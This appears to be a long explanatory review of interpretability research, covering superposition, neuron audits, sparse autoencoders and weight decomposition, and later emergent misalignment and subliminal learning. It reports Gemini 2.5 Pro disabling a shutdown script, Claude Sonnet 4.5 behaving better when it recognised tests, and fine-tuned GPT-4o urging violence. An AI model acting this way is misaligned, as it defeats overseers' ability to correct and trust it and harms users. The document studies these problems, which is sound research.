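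In the simplest case, a network has to represent five features in only two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important ones, places them at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare enough, it keeps all five and spaces their directions 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and non-neighbours by cos 144°, or −0.81. When feature 1 is present at full strength, reading along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A negative bias can remove the 0.31s, and slightly longer directions make up for what the bias subtracts from feature 1.

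We can choose settings by hand to see how well this works. With a squared length of 1.447 for each direction and a bias of −0.447, the network gives:

| Features present | Recovered features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at half strength | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single feature perfectly when it is at full strength, but too faintly when it is weaker. It reconstructs two neighbouring features too strongly. The worst error is in the last row, where the network misses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent.

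This is tolerable only if features seldom occur together. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, then whenever one is present, there is a 94% chance that at least one other is too. If each is present 5% of the time, the chance falls to 19%, and at 1% it is 4%. For rare features, the occasional mistake does less harm than leaving three features out.

Without the ReLU, the network can't filter out the overlaps, and it always learns only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks first began to represent the less important ones too, often placing two in exactly opposite directions, and later arranged features in other shapes.

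In the pentagon, each of the two hidden units responds to most or all of the five features, depending on the pentagon's orientation. Superposition in a real network would likewise make neurons look polysemantic, and researchers would have to find the feature directions before they could study anything else.

### What the toy model assumes

The toy model starts from a known list of features, each a single number that varies independently. In real data, features such as wheels and windscreens tend to appear together, and nobody has a complete list. The model also assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that most are usually absent, and that some matter more than others. Its task is to store and recover features, whereas a real network has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that small circuits for computing absolute values can work in superposition, but warned that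 it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Another assumption is that a feature is a direction, so that moving further along it means more of the same feature, and adding two directions means having both features. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. It also describes pairs of vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated third. These results show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning, but the vectors came from a search for exactly this behaviour, so they don't show that models normally encode features this way.

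### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who had worked on InceptionV1 with Olah, wrote that most neurons have understandable roles, so researchers can study them directly without untangling them first.

Part of the case is a new interpretation of the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's view that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, it has one role, which people missed because they described the pictures by the objects in them. But a clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things, so the interpretation is convincing only to the extent that it predicts how the neuron responds to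 other V shapes, and to cats and cars without one.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Olah published in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

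The strongest evidence against the idea that neurons are hard to interpret because the network ran out of room comes from a retrained InceptionV1. In the original network's last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, even though the network had no more room than the original.

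Cammarata then varied the size of the networks across a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks divided each category among several neurons. This contradicts superposition, which predicts that the smallest networks would pack unrelated things together. But the results come from one family of image classifiers and may not hold for language models, which have far more to store.

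For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one role and gains related roles, which lead to further roles in turn. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its roles were unrelated. Unlike in superposition, each step has a reason, so knowing some of a neuron's roles helps explain the others.

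### Poles and thresholds

A ReLU's activation is never negative, but the neurons of many current language models multiply two numbers and can give a positive or a negative result. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts that vector when its activation is negative. The positive and negative sides are called the neuron's poles, and they can respond to different things. Goodfire's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted poles instead of neurons.

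Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages count poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those neurons could still have two different jobs in total.

The figures also depend on how weak an activation the auditors count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. It has one function if they count only strong activations and several related functions if they count all of them. When Cammarata examined small samples of strong activations more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. The auditors must also decide whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or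 two. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and places little weight on any single number.

In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. That project scored how well automatically written explanations predicted the activations of neurons in a much older model, whereas the new audits, which produced the 90% figure, checked whether each pole had one main function. Some of the increase must therefore come from better tools and a different question, so the two percentages can't show how much more interpretable the models themselves have become.

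### Tests on language models

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model has groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the model's performance depends mostly on the few strongest activations, it matters less that the weak ones are hard to describe.

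That 2.9% is larger than it sounds. The scaling formula fitted to Chinchilla's data predicts a loss for Gopher only about 1.3% above Chinchilla's, although Gopher is noticeably weaker. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something useful.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions were useful. A second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the model used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron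 off. The researchers found that most neurons had one dominant role, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic.

Anonymous researchers at inneratom-ai repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A larger model may therefore be harder to follow even if it needs a smaller share of its neurons. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai included an expert that is always active.

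*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent evidence that neurons are clearer when we look at what they add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the apostle John, author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", which makes sense of a seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

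### Replies to Cammarata

Other researchers questioned how much the essay changes. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

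Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of the computation researchers can explain, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is an estimate of how many poles have a recognisable function. There is no agreed way to measure how much of the computation has been explained, so Hilton's figure is best taken as an expert's judgement that very little has been. Potts's criticism that the essay is a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, because the November studies tested some of the essay's claims. Those studies covered open models and didn't explain any large model as a whole.

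Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects a well-trained model that is close to full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more. In the original transformer, for example, each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons but wrote its results into a vector of 512 numbers, which it shared with every other layer.

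Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. Further evidence comes from a method that divides a model's weights into components. It produced fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition there would suggest more. The toy model fits this position quite well, because it compresses its features into a layer with no activation function, which resembles the residual stream more than a layer of MLP neurons.

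If Linsefors is right, researchers could describe individual neurons accurately and still struggle to follow the connections between them. Suppose one layer writes feature 1 of the pentagon into the residual stream and a later layer reads feature 2. If both directions have length 1, the connection between the two features has a strength of 0.31, even if it serves no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It points out that two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, so knowing the features perfectly would not make the connections easy to understand.

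### Labelled neurons and understood computation

The exclusive-or network shows how little a list of labels may explain about what a network computes. We can correctly label its first hidden unit "at least one input is 1" and its second "both inputs are 1". The output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), which gives exclusive-or. If we change the 2 to a 1, the network gives 1 when both inputs are 1, so it computes ordinary "or" instead. The same labels apply to both networks, which differ only in how the output unit combines the two hidden units.

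A language model has far more combinations of neurons to explain. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, but even correct labels for all of them wouldn't explain how they produce the answer together or what happens when they favor different answers.

If 2% of poles were unexplained in a model the size of the largest Gemma 3, about 53,000 poles would have no label. These could still be important, because a behaviour that appears only in rare situations may depend on neurons that are hardly ever active in the texts researchers use to label them.

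This matters because a main aim of the research is to predict what a model will do in untested situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reminds Goodfire of this aim. A description of a neuron is based on the inputs on which someone has observed it, so the "iy" neuron would have seemed simple to anyone whose examples didn't include "do it yourself".

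Labels can still be useful before anyone has a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

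## Methods for understanding a trained network

Understanding a network includes predicting what happens when someone changes part of it, and past observations alone cannot settle that.

Suppose a network has two hidden activations, h₁ and h₂, that both equal the input x, and its output is 3h₁. Both activations correlate with the output, and h₂ gives x exactly. But only h₁ causes the output, because setting h₁ to zero changes it and setting h₂ to zero does not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an activation like h₂ to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

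### Linear probes

Linear probes, which read board positions from the Othello model's activations, are classifiers of the simplest kind. For activations h, a probe for a single property computes

P(property present) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

and training adjusts only w and b, not the network's own weights.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for harmful requests in Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included tricks for disguising harmful requests that were absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The result was 1.0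 on the training data and 0.999 on the test data.

However, a probe learns whatever separates its examples. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. A probe also needs labels, so it can detect only properties that somebody has thought of.

### Changing activations

As in the Othello study, researchers find out whether a network uses information by changing its activations while it runs. If v is a direction of length 1, the two simplest changes are

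steering: h ← h + αv
ablation: h ← h − (h · v)v

Steering increases a feature, or decreases it if α is negative, and ablation removes it. In the earlier example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) encodes "this text is in French", and the activations (4, 3) measure 4.8 along it. Ablation turns them into (1.12, −0.84), which measure 0 along that direction and are unchanged at right angles to it. Researchers can also patch a network, which means copying in activations from a run on a different input.

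*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a practical use of interpretability. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 0% of the time, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

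When adding a vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour, the experiment needs a control, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers can add random vectors of the same length and check that they don't change the behaviour in the same way. Even if they don't, the original vector may represent more than the concept it is named after.

Ablation can also miss a cause. If the output is the larger of h₁ and h₂, and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both reduces the output to zero.

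### The J-space

Steering requires a direction, and in July 2026 Anthropic described a way to get one for every token in a model's vocabulary. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here showing how each number in the final residual stream responds to each number at an earlier layer ℓ. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions in the text:

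J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ
lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's final step for turning a vector into token scores, and norm is its usual normalisation. The lens lists the words that the activations tend to make more likely, now or later, though a listed word may never appear in the output.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

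Anthropic uses the name J-space for the combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it seems unusually important for reasoning. The researchers used another method to find directions for the hidden intermediates, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space contents fixed.

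Another experiment shows that a word in the lens can affect the model's output in some tasks and only correlate with it in others. The model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

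When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Anthropic likens the J-space to the "global workspace" from one theory of consciousness, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. The comparison is about function, and Anthropic states that the experiments do not show whether Claude has experiences.

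The method is less reliable than its best-known examples suggest. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked worst for number words, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The experiment does not show which. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

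### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for feature directions without needing labels or a vocabulary. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations h as a combination of a few items from a long list, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂f + b₂
loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The entries of f are called latents, and they usually far outnumber the entries of h. Each column of W₂ is one latent's direction, with length 1. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent will then represent one feature, even if the model stores its features in superposition.

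The penalty distorts what the autoencoder learns. If a single feature has strength s and the autoencoder records it as f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is recorded as 0. Some newer designs avoid this by penalising the number of active latents instead of their sizes.

Another distortion affects features that occur together. Suppose a model represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. With one latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal has strength √2 and gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by giving dogs their own latent, while its "animal" latent fires for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this feature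 absorption. Penalising the number of active latents does not remove the incentive, because using one latent still incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

Smith and colleagues used autoencoder latents to detect harmful requests. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They had expected the classifier to do better than the probe on new kinds of prompt, because using only a few meaningful latents should have made it less likely to learn accidental cues.

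Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones. But the comparison understates the usefulness of autoencoders, because the researchers had used one to discover the question-mark problem, and fixing that problem improved the ordinary probe too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match benefits of sparse autoencoders such as detecting poor data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the real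 features. Anthropic's interpretability team still finds autoencoders valuable for studying worrying behaviour, where researchers often do not know in advance what to look for.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how one feature leads to another on a single prompt, which a list of features does not. To build one, researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They then fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt, so that each feature's total input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. For example, an earlier feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. Removing the small contributions leaves a graph that a person can follow.

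*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, used such graphs to trace multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as *J-Space* (2026) recounts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This matched the graph's prediction, which is evidence that the graph described how the model reached its answer.

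Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoders miss part of each layer's output, and the graph shows this missing part as unexplained error. Because the method keeps attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words.

### Taking the weights apart

Probes, autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, while the computation that produces them is in the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and their co-workers at Goodfire divided the weights themselves. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

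W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is a piece's input direction and uᵢ is its output direction. A small remainder makes the sum exact. A second network estimates each piece's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps as few pieces important as possible while requiring the model to behave the same when the others are partly or wholly removed.

This must hold for any combination of removals. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same activation. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces together would wrongly count them as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the activation by 5. VPD uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combinations and trains against them.

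The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 for each token. Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it". But when the model ran with only the important pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search could still find removals that wrecked the output.

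A neat explanation of a model's output can be misleading. After "The princess lost", one model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found six pieces of the model that, on their own, raised this to 0.895. The pieces formed two sensible paths, one carrying femaleness from "princess" and the other detecting that "lost" often precedes a pronoun. But when a search restored the worst combination of other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 under the same test. The six pieces were enough to produce "her" but left out most of what suppresses competing predictions. The researchers believe the same problem affects much of the earlier work that picked out small circuits without such a test.

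Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also describes a change whose effect the researchers could predict. They rewrote a part of the model that recognised the eyes of emoticons so that it favoured the letter "o" next, and the edited model then gave every emoticon a shocked face. The edit needed no training and had few side effects, though fine-tuning still did somewhat better.

### Networks trained to be sparse

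Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read from the start. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be exactly zero, which left each unit with only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

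One circuit determines whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one neuron detects the opening mark and another identifies which kind it is. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The researchers confirmed that this small circuit was enough for the task and that removing its parts broke the behaviour.

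The team estimates that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. A sparse model is also a different network, so understanding it does not explain the ordinary models that people already use. The team took a step towards explaining those models with early attempts to link sparse models to them.

### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

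In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks that today's models make possible (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and concluded that it had learned little from those scores about whether the autoencoders were useful.

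The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network, and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

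One objection to judging interpretability research by task scores is that it discourages work aimed at understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods which look inside a model have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so only the research that outperforms them survives. A commenter on the DeepMind essay adds that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful for. The essay accepts that some researchers should keep doing basic science, and warns that a lie detector could pass its benchmark by catching only open admissions of lying.

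That warning is also the best argument for continuing with full reverse engineering. Scoring a method on a task requires cases with known answers, and nobody has those for a kind of deception that no model has yet shown. An account of the mechanism might still cover it. DeepMind's results are good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders as detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether researchers can reverse engineer a network's weights. The successes in reverse engineering have so far come from very small models, so pragmatic methods have the stronger record on the models people use.

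### A theory of training

A different route is to explain what training does to networks in general, without dissecting any particular one. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of this kind is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would predict overall quantities, such as the loss, the sharpness or the typical size of a change in the activations, from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They give five kinds of evidence, each with a parallel in physics:

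- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear ones, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
- Limits such as infinite width make learning easier to analyse, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, including scaling laws and the edge of stability, as Hooke's law does for the stretch of a spring.
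- Researchers can separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate, as physicists do when they rewrite an equation without units.
- Different networks often behave alike and learn similar representations, as quite different materials do near a change of phase.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and the study of circuits to be its biology. A biologist studying a heart relies on physics to explain how fluids flow, but has to examine the heart to find its valves. Similarly, a theory of training might define a feature exactly or explain why a circuit forms, and researchers would discover circuits for the theory to explain. The theory would omit detail by design, because a description as detailed as the network itself would not be useful.

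*Quick Paper Review*, a post on LessWrong, objects that learning mechanics falls short of a theory of deep learning because it does not try to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. The post also finds few practical results. The main exception is the rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones, and engineers can reach similar rules by experiment or with very simple models. One commenter concludes from the theory's weak connection to leading models that the missing part is probably a theory of the data.

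The objection about particular networks is correct, as the modular-addition network shows. A theory of training might predict that such a network will come to use waves, and roughly when. But the frequencies depend on the random starting weights, so someone has to look inside a given network to learn which five it uses. Similarly, we might want to know whether a particular language model is trying to please its grader, and a prediction about the average outcome of training would not tell us.

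## What training can and cannot control

To train a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, a developer collects example requests, supplies good answers or scores the model's own, and lets gradient descent change whichever weights improve the result. The developer cannot write the rule directly into the weights, because nobody knows how. Training makes refusals more likely on requests like those in the training data, but the same weight changes can affect how the model answers every other request.

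Developers most often control a model by changing its training examples or rewards. After training, they can also steer its activations or edit its weights directly. They can also test the finished model and withhold it from users if it is faulty, though this doesn't change the network itself.

### How training on one task changes another

Suppose three numbers measure how harmful a model's answers are about code, health and money, with 0 meaning harmless:

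code = s + a
health = s + b
money = s + c

All four weights start at 0. Training then pushes the code number to 1. The slopes for s and a are equal, so both weights rise to 0.5. Because the subjects share s, the health and money numbers also rise to 0.5, even though training included no examples about either.

A developer who notices the problem with health can start again and add health examples with a target of 0. Gradient descent then settles at s = 1/3, a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. The health number is back at 0, but the money number is still 0.33, and tests on code and health alone would not reveal this.

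In a real network, a small gradient step on loss A changes another loss, B, by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses side effects using this kind of expansion, and the neural tangent kernel expresses the same idea. Training on A leaves B unchanged only if their gradients are at right angles. A language model uses many of the same weights for every subject, so there is no reason to expect the angles to be exactly right. Even small effects can add up over thousands of training steps.

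### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

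*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model that Betley's team trained on code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

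Training on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so fine-tuning does not cause misalignment simply by weakening earlier safety training.

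Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Because a reward carries so little information, they suspect the training strengthened something the model already contained.

### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the narrow data, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

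To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They took the 1,000 that grew most active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The most effective at controlling misalignment was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

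Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, after prompts that described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. When these directions were added to the original model's activations, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

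These experiments show that persona directions can cause broad misbehaviour, but they do not fully explain why fine-tuning strengthens those directions. In Nadaf's model, insecure code with an educational framing led to misaligned answers at least as often as plain insecure code did (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%), so the best-known evidence about intent did not hold for this model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same material did.

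A rival explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and others, is that a model learns to misbehave broadly because the optimiser finds that solution more easily than the narrow one. Both explanations could be right, since an existing persona may be what makes the broad solution easy to find. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open because researchers have tested the two explanations on different models and data.

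### Repairs that may only hide the problem

Wang and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment in the model trained on insecure code with only 35 steps of fine-tuning, using four good examples in each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after training on secure code and to 0.5% after training on correct health advice. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the wider misalignment better than the original habit.

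*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Some fixes only keep the problem from showing up in the usual tests. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments with three of them: mixing harmless data into the training set, fine-tuning the model on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which permits the bad behaviour during training. After each, the model looked aligned on general questions but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original training data.

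The problem is also hard to measure. Domingues and colleagues point out that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. When they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, some models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in very different ways. A fix that lowers the overall rate may therefore miss the behaviour that matters most in a particular use.

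### Subliminal learning

Filtering bad examples out of the training data may not be enough to prevent bad behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although the training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and showed that a student could pick up misaligned behaviour from its teacher in the same way.

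Their explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Let d be the teacher's small change from those weights, and let J be the table of slopes showing how the outputs on some unrelated input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student reduces half the squared difference with a learning rate of α, its first step is

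Δθ = αJᵀJd

Multiplying matching entries of this step and the teacher's change, and adding the results, gives

d · Δθ = α|Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards that change whenever the outputs it copies differ from its own. Suppose the teacher acquired a trait by one gradient step on some loss L, so that d = −η∇L. The student's step then changes L by about −(α/η)|Jd|², so the student also picks up some of the trait, whatever the input was.

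For example, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v. The strength of a trait is u + v, and the output on an unrelated input is 2u − v. Teacher and student both start at u = v = 0. The teacher moves to (1, 1), which raises its unrelated output to 1. A student trained to copy only this output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves to (0.2, −0.1) in one step. Its trait strength is now 0.1, although nothing in its training measured the trait.

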